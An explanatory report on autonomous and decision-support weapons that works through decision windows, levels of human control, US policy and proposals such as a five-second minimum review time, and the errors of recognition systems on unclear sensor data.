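# Machine Speed, Human Judgment and Unclear Sensor Data in Autonomous Combat

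## How an automated engagement works and where people can intervene

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action once a person has switched them on. Warships and air-defence batteries have carried them for decades, mainly against missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to handle one by one. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, where or when, and not every such weapon uses artificial intelligence. The speed of these weapons saves lives when a threat is real, but it can also leave a person too little time to check whether the threat is real.

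A warship in a narrow strait might detect an object 40 kilometres away, closing at 250 metres per second, a speed consistent with both an airliner and some anti-ship missiles. The object does not answer the ship's radio query. A civil air route crosses the strait, so it could be an airliner with a faulty transponder (the radio set that answers such queries), a military aircraft heading elsewhere, or an attacker. At its present speed it will reach the ship in 160 seconds, and if the crew is going to fire, it must do so some time before then. The crew could kill the people aboard an airliner by firing, or lose the ship to a missile by holding fire.

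The decision window is the time between the first usable warning and the last moment at which firing can still stop the threat. How much does faster fighting shorten this window, and what does an automated system do if the data are still unclear when it closes? Human crews also misread data under the same deadline, so evaluating a machine requires comparing its errors with theirs. Decisions become harder in fragmented engagements, where fighting splits into many small encounters, each with its own deadline and only partial information about the overall situation. For example, another ship may have already identified the object but have no working link to share the identification.

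### From detection to assessment

An engagement is the sequence of detecting, tracking, identifying and firing on a target. It begins when a radar compares the strength of an echo with a threshold. A low threshold lets waves, rain and birds set off false alarms, but with a high one the radar may not report a small missile near the sea surface until the missile is close. An operator can adjust the radar, or compare a detection with what a camera or another ship shows, but cannot check an echo that the radar has discarded.

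Software then joins successive echoes into a track, the record a system keeps of one moving object. It predicts the object's next position from its last position and speed, looks for a new echo near that point and uses any it finds to correct the estimate. When two aircraft cross paths, the software may attach new echoes to the wrong tracks, so that each aircraft carries the other's identity label.

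New tracks are also imprecise. If the radar's elevation angle is typically off by 0.1 degree, the measured height at 40 kilometres is off by about 70 metres. A climb rate calculated from two readings four seconds apart is then off by about 25 metres per second (√2 × 70 / 4). An airliner climbs or descends at perhaps 10 metres per second, so the two readings cannot show whether the object is climbing away or diving at the ship. Taking the readings twenty seconds apart reduces the error to about 5 metres per second. A person can watch the track for jumps and wait for it to settle, but waiting uses up part of the decision window.

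In the identification step, the system gives each object a label such as friend, neutral, unknown or hostile. The main tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. Civil aircraft answer a related query with their own codes. The software combines the result with the object's speed, height, distance from known air routes and any radar signals it gives off, using either fixed rules or a classifier trained on examples. People can do more at this step than at any other. They can call the aircraft on an emergency frequency, look up scheduled flights, ask a neighbouring ship, send a fighter to look, or overrule the label.

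To rank threats, the software calculates how soon each object would arrive and how close it would pass if it kept its course, then sorts the objects into a list accordingly. An operator can reorder the list. Any mistake in the labels affects the ranking, so an airliner mislabelled as hostile moves towards the top as it steadily approaches.

Systems differ most in the next step, the firing decision. In some, a person decides whether to give the order. In others, the software fires automatically if the track meets conditions the crew set beforehand (a minimum speed, a maximum height, a sector of sky, no reply identifying it as friendly), though a person can veto the shot.

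The crew's options narrow quickly after firing. A crew can stop a gun between bursts. It can sometimes divert or destroy a missile that depends on guidance from the ship, but usually not one that homes by itself. In the last stage, assessment, the radar shows whether the target has slowed, broken up or vanished, and the system or the crew ends the engagement or fires again. A crew with enough time can fire once and check the result before firing again, but when time is short it may launch two missiles together without that check.

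### Levels of human control

With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after a person approves that engagement. With a human on the loop, it fires by itself unless a supervising person stops it. Under full autonomy, either nobody supervises the engagement or nobody can stop it.

In the first two arrangements, a slow decision has opposite effects. If the person is still thinking when the window closes, a weapon with a human in the loop has not fired, which leaves the ship exposed. A weapon with a human on the loop has fired by then, which puts the airliner at risk.

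Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to set limits on these weapons, pointed out in April 2026 that four familiar systems can already fire, under defined conditions, without a person ordering each shot. Phalanx is a radar-directed rapid-fire gun that defends the last few kilometres around a ship. In automatic mode it searches for targets, tracks them, fires and checks the result, and the crew can halt it. Aegis connects a warship's radar to its missiles. Its crew can order every launch by hand or let the system fire on radar tracks that meet conditions the crew has set in advance. Patriot, the land-based air-defence system whose batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, has one mode in which an operator orders each launch and another in which the system launches unless the operator stops it. The level of human control therefore depends on the mode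 as much as on the system, and a crew that expects a mass attack can change the mode with a switch.

The fourth example, Harpy, is a loitering munition, a small expendable aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Harpy looks for radar emissions, and no one approves the particular radar it hits. Other loitering munitions send pictures to an operator who picks the target, which keeps a human in the loop unless the radio link is lost, for example to jamming. Americans for Responsible Innovation regards the loss of the link as the strongest operational case for autonomy, because a weapon that couldn't act on its own would be useless, and also as the most dangerous case, because no one could call the weapon back.

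Decision-support systems recommend an identification, a target or an action to a person who decides, and they don't fire weapons themselves. The best-known American example is Maven, which began in 2017 as software for finding objects in drone footage. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes its algorithm as surfacing targets and leaving people to decide what to do with them. Such a system can weaken human judgment in practice even though a person formally makes the decision. It may produce recommendations faster than anyone can examine them. It also invites automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice or fail to act because the machine gave no alert.

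Some analysts no longer accept the boundary. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington research institute, argues that software which fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system, whatever delivers the explosive. That goes too far for software that only recommends, because a person who has time to refuse can still prevent the attack. But when that person has only four seconds per recommendation, the job differs little from supervising an automatic weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Part of the trouble is that people use "autonomous" to describe both who gives the order and how much thought goes into it.

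### Deliberation, unclear inputs and erratic reactions

A person who approves an engagement exercises judgment only if they can seek further evidence, consider another explanation of what the sensors show, and refuse. On the ship, the crew needs time for a second IFF query or a radio call, enough knowledge of the air routes to consider that the contact might be an airliner, and an arrangement that keeps the weapon from firing if they say "no" or "not yet". A crew that has a veto but only one screen, fed by one radar, cannot seek further evidence. A tired operator who has seen nothing but missiles all week may be unable to consider another explanation.

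How much deliberation a case needs depends on how unclear the input is. Noise is the simplest cause, as with the climb rate above. A missing IFF reply is harder to interpret because it could mean a broken transponder, a wrong code, an antenna blocked by the aircraft's own wing, or an enemy. Suppose that one unidentified track in a hundred is an attacker, that attackers never reply, and that one harmless aircraft in twenty fails to reply. Among 10,000 tracks, 100 attackers and 495 harmless aircraft then stay silent, so silence raises the probability of an attack from 1 per cent to about 17 per cent. If half of all unidentified tracks were attackers, the same silence would raise it to 95 per cent. How strongly silence suggests an attack therefore depends on how much civil traffic is in the air, and the crew or the designers have to get that figure from another source.

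Sensors can also conflict, for instance when the radar indicates a large object and the infrared camera a small, hot one. Averaging the two readings may describe an object that does not exist, so it is more useful to work out which sensor has failed, or whether there are two objects. An opponent may also cause the conflict deliberately with decoys, jamming or false codes. More data of the same kind does not help then, because all of it may come from the opponent.

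Finally, the object may be unfamiliar. The data a system receives in use can differ from the data it was built on, a problem called distribution shift. Americans for Responsible Innovation give the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do worse over Russia or Germany, and warn that such a model can return a wrong answer with high confidence. Fixed rules can also fail on unfamiliar objects, because programmers can write conditions only for cases they have thought of. The group's narrower point in favour of these older systems is that engineers can trace afterwards which rule produced the error.

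An erratic reaction is a large or inconsistent change in action after a small or uninformative change in input. A change is small if it is within the sensor's normal error. It is uninformative if it is equally likely whether the object is an attacker or an airliner, such as a flicker on one camera frame or a new track number. A friendly IFF reply is brief and faint but very informative, so a system that stops an attack because of one is reacting correctly.

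Some abrupt changes in a system's response are unavoidable because a weapon either fires or doesn't. If software fires at an estimated attack probability of 0.90, it holds fire at 0.89 and fires at 0.91. Designers can add other actions near that threshold, such as another query, a warning or abstention, which lets an unsure system withhold a classification, hold fire or hand over to a person. But holding fire against a real missile means accepting the hit, and a system that hands over four seconds before the deadline leaves a person with the hardest cases and no time to deliberate.

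A system can be consistently wrong. A classifier that labels every school bus an armoured vehicle is dangerous, but it would pass a stability test because it is not erratic. People can also be erratic in this sense, as when an operator reports the same altitude readings as a climb and, a minute later, as a dive.

### What the rules require

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A revised version took effect on 25 January 2023. It created a working group to support senior reviews of new weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Section 3 of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated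 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue another update. The deadline passed on 3 September. It is unclear whether a new version has replaced the 2023 one, so the requirements below are from 2023.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop or set a minimum time for the judgment. Weapons must undergo realistic testing and must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must break it off or ask an operator before continuing, which amounts to a duty to abstain in that situation. New autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, but supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment do not. The ship in the strait falls under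 this exception. The department can also waive requirements, and *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text in AGORA, requires the secretary to give notice when it does.

The US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum, worried that a hasty revision of the directive might shorten testing or reduce the human judgment it protects. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to go further than the current text and require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Five seconds is enough time to refuse an engagement, but hardly enough to look for more evidence. The proposal also exempts time-critical defensive systems and lets commanders obtain waivers, so it would not cover the cases where time is shortest.

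Targeting doctrine is moving towards human supervision of AI. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision that describes a future change from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported this from Bloomberg's reading of the unpublished document. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true if the official was describing current practice.

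The law of armed conflict binds the people who use a weapon, whatever its level of autonomy. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers, in case of doubt, to treat a person as a civilian (Article 50) and to presume that an object normally in civilian use, such as a house or a school, serves no military purpose (Article 52). Article 57 requires them to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A separate clause requires all reasonable precautions when fighting at sea or in the air. The United States has not joined the protocol, but customary rules still require it to distinguish civilians from military targets and avoid excessive civilian harm.

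The lawyer Charles Trumbull, in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), explains that the law requires reasonable, good-faith assessments based on the information attackers have or should have, rather than certainty. He gives the example of an imaginary loitering munition that recognises 99 per cent of armoured vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. How often its alarms would be wrong also depends on how many of each vehicle are present. If there were ten buses for every armoured vehicle, the munition would flag about as many buses as armoured vehicles, so about half its alarms would be false.

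Trumbull proposes using human judgment earlier. The commander launches the munition at night, when buses are empty, bars it from flying within 500 feet of schools, and chooses a smaller warhead for built-up areas. These precautions can make an attack lawful without anyone watching the final dive. They work when the commander can foresee the source of confusion, but help much less with an unexpected airliner. They are also less effective after a delay, because a loitering munition may strike hours or days after launch, when the facts behind the commander's judgment may have changed.

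States have not agreed on a treaty specifically for autonomous weapons. The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, which 163 states had called for at the United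 Nations a month earlier. Until the parties agree on something more, the existing law on doubt and precautions applies, and it does not specify how many seconds a human must have to make a judgment.

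## Calculations of the time left for a human decision

The law sets no minimum time for a human judgment. In air defence, the target's distance and speed limit the time available, and for a single missile a crew can calculate that limit with simple arithmetic.

### From detection range to a deadline

A sea-skimming missile stays below a ship's radar horizon until it is close. In normal atmospheric conditions, a radar can detect a target out to about 4.12 × (√a + √t) kilometres, where a is the height of the antenna and t the height of the target, both in metres. For an antenna 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, the range is 27.6 kilometres. The figures in this example are illustrative and describe no particular ship.

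Suppose the ship's interceptor, a defensive missile, averages 900 metres per second. The crew wants it to hit the attacker no closer than 5 kilometres, which leaves room for a last attempt with a gun. The interceptor needs 5.6 seconds to fly 5 kilometres, so it must leave the ship 5.6 seconds before the attacker reaches that line. The radar and its software also need 10 seconds to form a usable track. The decision window is what remains:

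window = (detection range − interception range) / missile speed − interception range / interceptor speed − processing time

A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers the 22.6 kilometres from the horizon to the 5-kilometre line in 75 seconds. Tracking and interceptor flight take 15.6 of those seconds (5.6 + 10), which leaves the crew about 60 seconds to decide. At 1,000 metres per second, the missile covers the distance in 22.6 seconds and the crew has about 7. A little over three times the speed cuts the decision time to less than an eighth, because the 15.6 seconds stay the same. At about 1,450 metres per second, the crew has no time to decide.

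| Missile speed | Window in the basic example | Track formed in 5 seconds instead of 10 | First warning from a ship 20 km further forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 60 s | 65 s | 126 s |
| 600 m/s | 22 s | 27 s | 55 s |
| 1,000 m/s | 7 s | 12 s | 27 s |

Faster software adds 5 seconds in every row, which hardly matters against the slow missile but nearly doubles the time against the fast one. Earlier detection adds more time. An aircraft at 3,000 metres has a horizon of about 235 kilometres for the same missile, although its radar would still have to distinguish the missile from the waves. The ship detected the unidentified object in the strait at a distance of 40 kilometres, moving at 250 metres per second. Under the same assumptions, the crew would have about two minutes to decide.

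A crew that wants time for a second attempt has to decide sooner. If it needs 5 seconds to see whether the first interceptor worked, the time to decide against the slow missile falls from 60 seconds to about 46. Against the fast missile, the first interceptor would have to leave the ship about 5 seconds before the radar could detect the missile, so the crew would have to fire two interceptors at once or rely on a single shot.

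The formula assumes that the missile flies straight at a constant speed and that the radar detects it the moment it clears the horizon. The real window is usually shorter, because waves often delay detection and an interceptor is slow just after launch. The 5-kilometre line is a choice, and moving it in to 2 kilometres would add about 6 seconds against the fast missile. However, the last attempt would then take place at very short range, with more danger from wreckage.

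Real crews report similar numbers. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then deputy commander of American forces in the Middle East, said the anti-ship ballistic missiles fired from Yemen travelled at about 3,000 miles per hour, or 1,340 metres per second. Such missiles arrive from high altitude, so a ship can see them from much further away than it can see a sea-skimmer. In a television interview transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, said he could see the missiles one to two minutes out and had 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do. His decision therefore takes between 8 and 25 per cent of the warning time.

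### USS Gravely's last line of defence

CENTCOM (2024), the American military command for the region, announced that the Houthis, the armed movement that controls part of Yemen, had fired a cruise missile towards the Red Sea at about 11.30 p.m. on 30 January 2024. It said the American destroyer USS Gravely shot the missile down and suffered no damage. *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Navy Times, 2024) cites a senior defence official who said the ship had used its Phalanx gun. American officials told Bertrand (2024), for *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, that destroyers in the area had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more.

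Carl Schuster, a retired navy captain, estimated that the missile was flying at about 600 miles per hour (270 metres per second) and was four seconds from the ship when a burst of two or three seconds destroyed it. Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* reports this estimate and gives the distance as one mile, which the missile would cover in six seconds at that speed. The figures are consistent if the gun opened fire at about a mile and the missile kept approaching during the burst. At eight miles, the missile would have been 48 seconds away.

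A person can do very little in six seconds, but the crew may have had longer. With the detection range and delays of the example above, a missile at 270 metres per second leaves nearly 70 seconds for a decision. The crew would have had no time to decide on an interceptor only if the radar had first detected the missile about 9 kilometres away, which is possible. Jan van Tol, another retired captain, told Navy Times that a ship may not detect a low-flying missile until it is well inside the range of the longer-range interceptors. He also thought the crew might have fired the ship's larger gun and missed. Naval News' *Close Call in the Red Sea* suggests that Phalanx may have been a deliberate, cheap choice, since destroyers of this class can carry missiles with ranges of 30 to 200 nautical miles.

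The defence official would not explain the choice, and neither Navy Times nor Lendon reports when the ship first detected the missile or whether the gun was in automatic mode. The incident is therefore good evidence of how little time is left at the end, but it does little to show that human deliberation used up the time before that.

Even a successful shot could endanger the ship. Schuster estimated that about 2 per cent of the debris from a subsonic missile might reach the ship after a Phalanx hit, but up to 70 per cent from a supersonic or ballistic one. A crew facing faster missiles therefore has a strong reason to fire early, which means accepting a less certain identification.

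### Many tracks, few people and broken links

The formula covers one crew facing one missile. In fragmented engagements, a person may still be judging one object when the next appears, and the wait for that person's attention uses up the time left to decide on the new object.

Suppose one person reviews every track and needs 10 seconds on average, much as USS Mason's captain does. If a new track arrives every 15 seconds on average, the work fills two thirds of the person's time, a share known in queueing theory as the load. The mean time from a track's arrival to the decision about it, including the wait, is 10/(1 − load), or 30 seconds. If a track arrives every 11 seconds, the load rises by about a third, to 91 per cent, but the mean time nearly quadruples, to 110 seconds.

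Averages do not show how many decisions come too late. In this model, when a track arrives every 15 seconds, about one decision in seven comes after the slower missile's 60-second window has closed. When a track arrives every 11 seconds, more than half come too late. If tracks arrive faster than one every 10 seconds, the queue grows for as long as the attack lasts.

The model assumes that tracks arrive at random and independently, and that review times vary widely around their average, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The person takes the tracks in order and never gives up on one. Each of these assumptions can fail:

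- If every review took exactly 10 seconds, the mean times would fall to 20 and 60 seconds.
- A crew that sorts tracks by urgency will meet more deadlines, provided the sorting is right.
- An attacker can send missiles together. If eight arrive at once, the person reaches a decision on the last after 80 seconds, even if the sky was empty all day.
- People under pressure may speed up, but then they may also examine each track less carefully.

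The early fighting in the Red Sea rarely came near these loads. Task & Purpose reports that during the destroyer USS Carney's deployment, the Houthis fired twelve attack drones and two cruise missiles over ten hours, an average of one every 43 minutes. Most interceptions involved one or two targets at a time, and van Tol thought it was still unclear how crews would cope with coordinated salvos.

Data links affect these calculations because they let units divide the work. Two ships, each with one reviewer, might together face a track every 11 seconds. If they share a queue from which either reviewer can take the next track, the mean time is about 13 seconds. If they lose the link but had already split the sky between them, each faces a track every 22 seconds and the mean is about 18 seconds. If they lose the link and both see the whole sky, each has to review every track alone and the mean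 returns to 110 seconds.

If the link to the forward ship in the table above breaks, its neighbour has 7 seconds against the fast missile instead of 27. The ships also can't share evidence, such as an IFF reply that only one of them received. Neither ship knows what the other is about to do, so both may fire at the same missile, or each may leave it to the other. In Scientific American's 2020 *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey warned that jamming could have the same effect within a swarm of autonomous weapons.

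Faster software at each unit does not replace the missing information. It may even reach a confident answer sooner from half the evidence.

### Does speed force delegation?

Military writers often discuss speed in terms of a cycle described by John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and strategist: observe, orient (make sense of what one has observed), decide, and act. A popular argument for removing people from decisions to fire is that the side that completes the cycle faster wins, and a person is the slowest step in it.

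A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, argues that software can cut the time needed to observe and orient to almost nothing but cannot speed up a human decision. It concludes that a force that keeps a person at the "decide" step will lose to one that doesn't. The piece limits this claim to a particular class of decisions and accepts that people should make most of the others.

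Deciding faster helps mainly when a slower decision would miss the deadline. An interceptor launched too late is useless, however good the judgment behind it. But if the window is 60 seconds, a ship that fires after 5 seconds has little advantage over one that fires after 40, because both still have time for a second attempt. The faster ship also loses 35 seconds in which it could have found out that it was wrong.

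Taking time to call an aircraft before firing can prevent many mistaken attacks. In the earlier example of 10,000 unidentified tracks, 100 attackers and 495 harmless aircraft failed to answer the radio query. A crew that fires at once on every silent track attacks all 495 harmless aircraft. If four out of five of them would answer a 20-second voice call, calling first spares 396. There is time for the call if the threat is a missile flying at 300 metres per second, but not if it is flying at 1,000. Mistaken shots also use up the navy's standard interceptors, which cost up to $4 million each and which a destroyer carries in limited numbers. If both sides have automated their fire, a mistaken shot may draw return fire before anyone can explain the mistake.

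Sharkey illustrates the danger of fast decisions with the false alarm of 1983, when Soviet warning computers reported five American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, waited and reported a malfunction. The satellites had misidentified sunlight on clouds as rocket engines. Sharkey claims that an autonomous system would have fired in response to the same data. That depends on the system's rules. Designers could require confirmation from a second kind of sensor, but the system would then respond more slowly.

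The human decision is not always the slowest step. On USS Mason, the captain's decision takes 9 to 15 seconds of a warning that lasts one or two minutes. In the illustrative engagement, a 10-second decision takes no longer than forming the track. The person becomes the bottleneck when tracks pile up, but a second reviewer cuts the mean time from 110 seconds to 13. Poor displays may also cause much of the human delay. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) models the person and the machine as two cycles that run at different speeds and pass information to each other. In its invented example of an air traffic controller, advice that the controller can't understand in time cancels the machine's benefit. Clearer advice would shorten the human step without removing it.

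Paul Scharre, a researcher on autonomous weapons, argues that a person could keep authorising targets without adding much delay, since people don't steer homing missiles by hand today (quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation). This is convincing for a weapon with a working link and a few targets, but it doesn't apply to one that has lost contact.

Even if both premises hold, delegation is justified only if there is no better way to save time and the errors the machine makes alone do less harm than the delay the person causes. Placing a radar further forward can save more time than removing a 10-second review. Commanders can also make part of the decision earlier, for example by allowing automatic fire only in a sector where no civil aircraft fly. The case for delegation is strong for a missile at 1,000 metres per second in such a sector, but much weaker on a civil air route, where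 the same 7 seconds are too short to rule out an airliner.

Many military decisions have no such deadline. A depot or a parked vehicle will often still be there in an hour, so the attacker can choose how long to spend on the decision. In September 2026 the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a human rights commission of the US Congress that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She doubted that a person supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time, and said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The same article also reports that the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy aims for fast "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Some of this haste is justified, because a mobile launcher may drive away.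 But when the purpose is to strike more targets per day, as with the high rates reported from Iran, a commander can slow down.

The Cipher Brief draws much of its evidence from computer security, where an industry tracker measures how long attackers take to exploit a newly disclosed weakness. The average fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. Those figures support automating software repairs, which a technician can usually undo, but they are little help in judging missile strikes, which are irreversible, a distinction the piece itself makes. Its better argument is that people who approve everything add delay without catching errors. For such cases, it recommends either slowing the system enough for people to review its decisions properly, or admitting that the machine decides and designing controls accordingly.

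### A five-second minimum

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision. ARI analyst Jacqueline Viteznik explains the rule's scope and reasoning in *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*. It would cover attacks on people and on "platforms" such as vehicles and ships when time is not critical. It would exempt systems that destroy incoming munitions, including Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles within milliseconds, and guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells. Commanders who waived the rule would have to notify Congress.

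The figure comes mainly from a laboratory study of drivers who looked at a traffic scene before taking over from an automated car. The group interprets the results to mean that people understand almost nothing in under 3 seconds, improve up to about 7 seconds and gain little after that. A traffic scene is easier to interpret than a radar screen because the driver can see the other cars, and they aren't disguised. An operator with an unclear track needs more evidence, such as a transponder reply, and looking at the screen for five seconds won't provide it.

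The group's upper limit has weaker support. ARI cites research on identifying friendly forces in which positions about 10 seconds out of date made identification worse. That finding concerns old data, not extra time to think. An aircraft at 250 metres per second moves 2.5 kilometres in 10 seconds, so an old position can mislead anyone, however long they consider it. If the display keeps updating, waiting can improve the evidence.

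Five seconds may also be too short by the group's own account. In one of the friendly-fire accidents of 2003, a Patriot operator had less than 10 seconds and did not stop the launch. The group concludes that the difference between automatic and manual modes is meaningless in windows of 10 seconds or less, yet it proposes a five-second minimum. Viteznik replies that the minimum would not have fixed the problem but would make a fix possible, together with training and better displays. Sharkey would ask for far more time, because he writes that people who take less than a minute overlook contradictions and suppress doubt, although he names no particular study for that threshold. A one-minute rule would take up all the time available against the slower missile in the example.

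A five-second rule would take up 8 per cent of the 60-second window and about 70 per cent of the 7-second one, which explains the exemption for urgent defence. Viteznik admits that a long delay could give China or Russia an advantage if their weapons had none. She answers that Aegis and Patriot already leave supervisors a few seconds. But she puts those windows in the "low single-digit seconds", so some may be shorter than her own minimum, and they don't show that a five-second delay is harmless.

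A more serious problem is that the exemption depends on what the object is, which is the fact in doubt. A crew that believes an object is an incoming missile is exempt, even if the object is actually an airliner and the crew should have had the extra time. Congress could reduce the problem by exempting a system only where and when civil or friendly aircraft are unlikely, or by requiring some positive sign of a missile beyond high speed and radio silence. Either condition would sometimes delay a shot at a real missile.

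The proposal also measures elapsed time rather than the time an operator spends on each case. If software sends one operator twenty recommendations at once, all twenty clocks run out after five seconds, and the operator has had a quarter of a second for each. The law could limit how many recommendations one person may receive, or start each clock only when the person opens that case. It would also have to state whether the weapon fires if the person does nothing. The group wants a human in the loop to be the normal arrangement.

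For attacks that are not urgent, then, a minimum delay costs little and prevents the crudest form of automatic approval.

Congress has so far shown more interest in how humans control autonomous weapons than in how many seconds they have to decide. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft requires human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, enough monitoring data for the operator and records of how the system chose its targets. The association's summary mentions no minimum review time. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses, which could eventually provide real figures on how long operators had and how they used that time. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress, a policy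 institute, was still urging Congress to include firm limits in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

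## Tests of recognition and control systems on unclear inputs

Extra seconds improve a decision only if the sensors use them to gather evidence. A short calculation shows how quickly an ideal sensor's errors fall as it takes more readings. Real systems have done much worse in tests when conditions differed from those in their training data. A fatal 2018 car crash shows how recognition errors can also disrupt the system that acts on them.

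### From readings to scores and actions

A classifier takes measurements, such as an object's speed, height and radar echo, and calculates a score for each label it can assign. Most recent classifiers are neural networks, which learn the calculation from labelled examples. The scores are well calibrated if they match actual frequencies so that, for example, 80 per cent of the objects that score 0.8 for "missile" are missiles.

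A threshold turns the score into an action, and the best threshold depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If F is the harm of firing on a harmless object and M is the harm of holding fire against an attacker, firing does less expected harm once the probability of an attack exceeds F / (F + M). For a crew that considers firing on a harmless object nine times as bad as holding fire against an attacker, the threshold is 0.9. If the crew considers the two mistakes equally bad, it is 0.5.

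Take two equally likely types of object, airliners and missiles, and a single measurement that averages 0 for airliners and 1 for missiles. Noise spreads the readings around each average in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so the two types overlap heavily. With equal harms, the best rule is to call anything above 0.5 a missile. After one reading, this rule mislabels 31 per cent of objects. Averaging n independent readings divides the noise by √n, so that

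error rate = Φ(−√n / 2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The error falls to 19 per cent after three readings, 7 per cent after nine and 1 per cent after 22. The first two extra readings remove 12 percentage points of error, while the last thirteen remove only 6. If the sensor delivers one independent reading per second, the 22-second window against a missile at 600 metres per second is just long enough to reach 1 per cent. The 7-second window against a missile at 1,000 metres per second leaves an error of 9 per cent.

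A stricter threshold protects airliners but leaves the ship more exposed to missiles. With one reading and a threshold of 0.9, the software would fire at only 0.35 per cent of airliners, but also at only 4.5 per cent of missiles. After nine readings, with the same threshold, it would fire at 78 per cent of missiles and 1.3 per cent of airliners. Waiting for more readings therefore matters most to a crew that is unwilling to fire on weak evidence.

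The number of readings need not be the same for every object. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that stops once the evidence is strong enough. It tracks the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the object is a missile rather than an airliner. The log-odds start at zero because the two types are equally likely, and in this example each reading x adds x − 0.5. For an error rate of about 1 per cent, the test stops when the log-odds reach 4.6 or −4.6, which correspond to odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a missile or an airliner respectively.

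Wald's test needs about nine readings on average, instead of 22, because clear cases finish early. Unclear cases can take much longer, so the test may not reach a decision about a particular object before the deadline. Roughly one object in 25 is still undecided after 22 readings. If the deadline comes after nine readings, about four objects in ten are undecided, and a forced guess would be wrong for about one in six of those.

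### What the calculation leaves out

The error rates above apply only when the errors in the readings are independent. Ten pictures from one camera through the same patch of haze don't meet this condition, because the haze affects all ten. If the errors of any two readings have a correlation of 0.3, 22 readings give only about as much information as three independent ones, and the error rate is 19 per cent instead of 1. At that correlation, no number of readings would bring it below 18 per cent.

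Software that assumes independence would also overstate its certainty. In this example it would label about seven objects in ten with a reported probability above 99.9 per cent, and about one in nine of those labels would be wrong.

Distribution shift causes another kind of error. If hot weather raises all readings from airliners by 0.5, their average lies exactly on the threshold, and half of the airliners get the wrong label however many readings the software averages. An opponent can cause a similar shift deliberately. A missile that imitates an airliner well enough to produce readings around 0 would look more like an airliner with every reading. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar systems, lists jamming and deliberately altered inputs among the conditions that target recognition should withstand.

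Neural networks can also be overconfident, giving higher confidence scores than their accuracy justifies. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on medical images, reports that Guo and colleagues showed this for modern deep networks in general. Overconfidence matters most when the inputs also differ from the training data, because the system then lacks the low score that would make it wait.

### Recognition tests in radar and infrared images

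In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well classifiers identify vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images, which are built from radar echoes collected along a flight path. Their data set contains 194,324 images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken from a drone in a city, a factory, woodland and two kinds of open ground. They trained ten classifiers, then tested them in conditions that matched the training data and after changing one condition at a time.

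| Change between training and test | Best accuracy among the ten classifiers |
|---|---|
| None | 96.4% |
| Different radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Different polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 84.6% |
| Steeper viewing angles | 43.1% |
| Cluttered scenes instead of open ground | 33.6% |
| Sides of the vehicle not seen in training | 29.0% |

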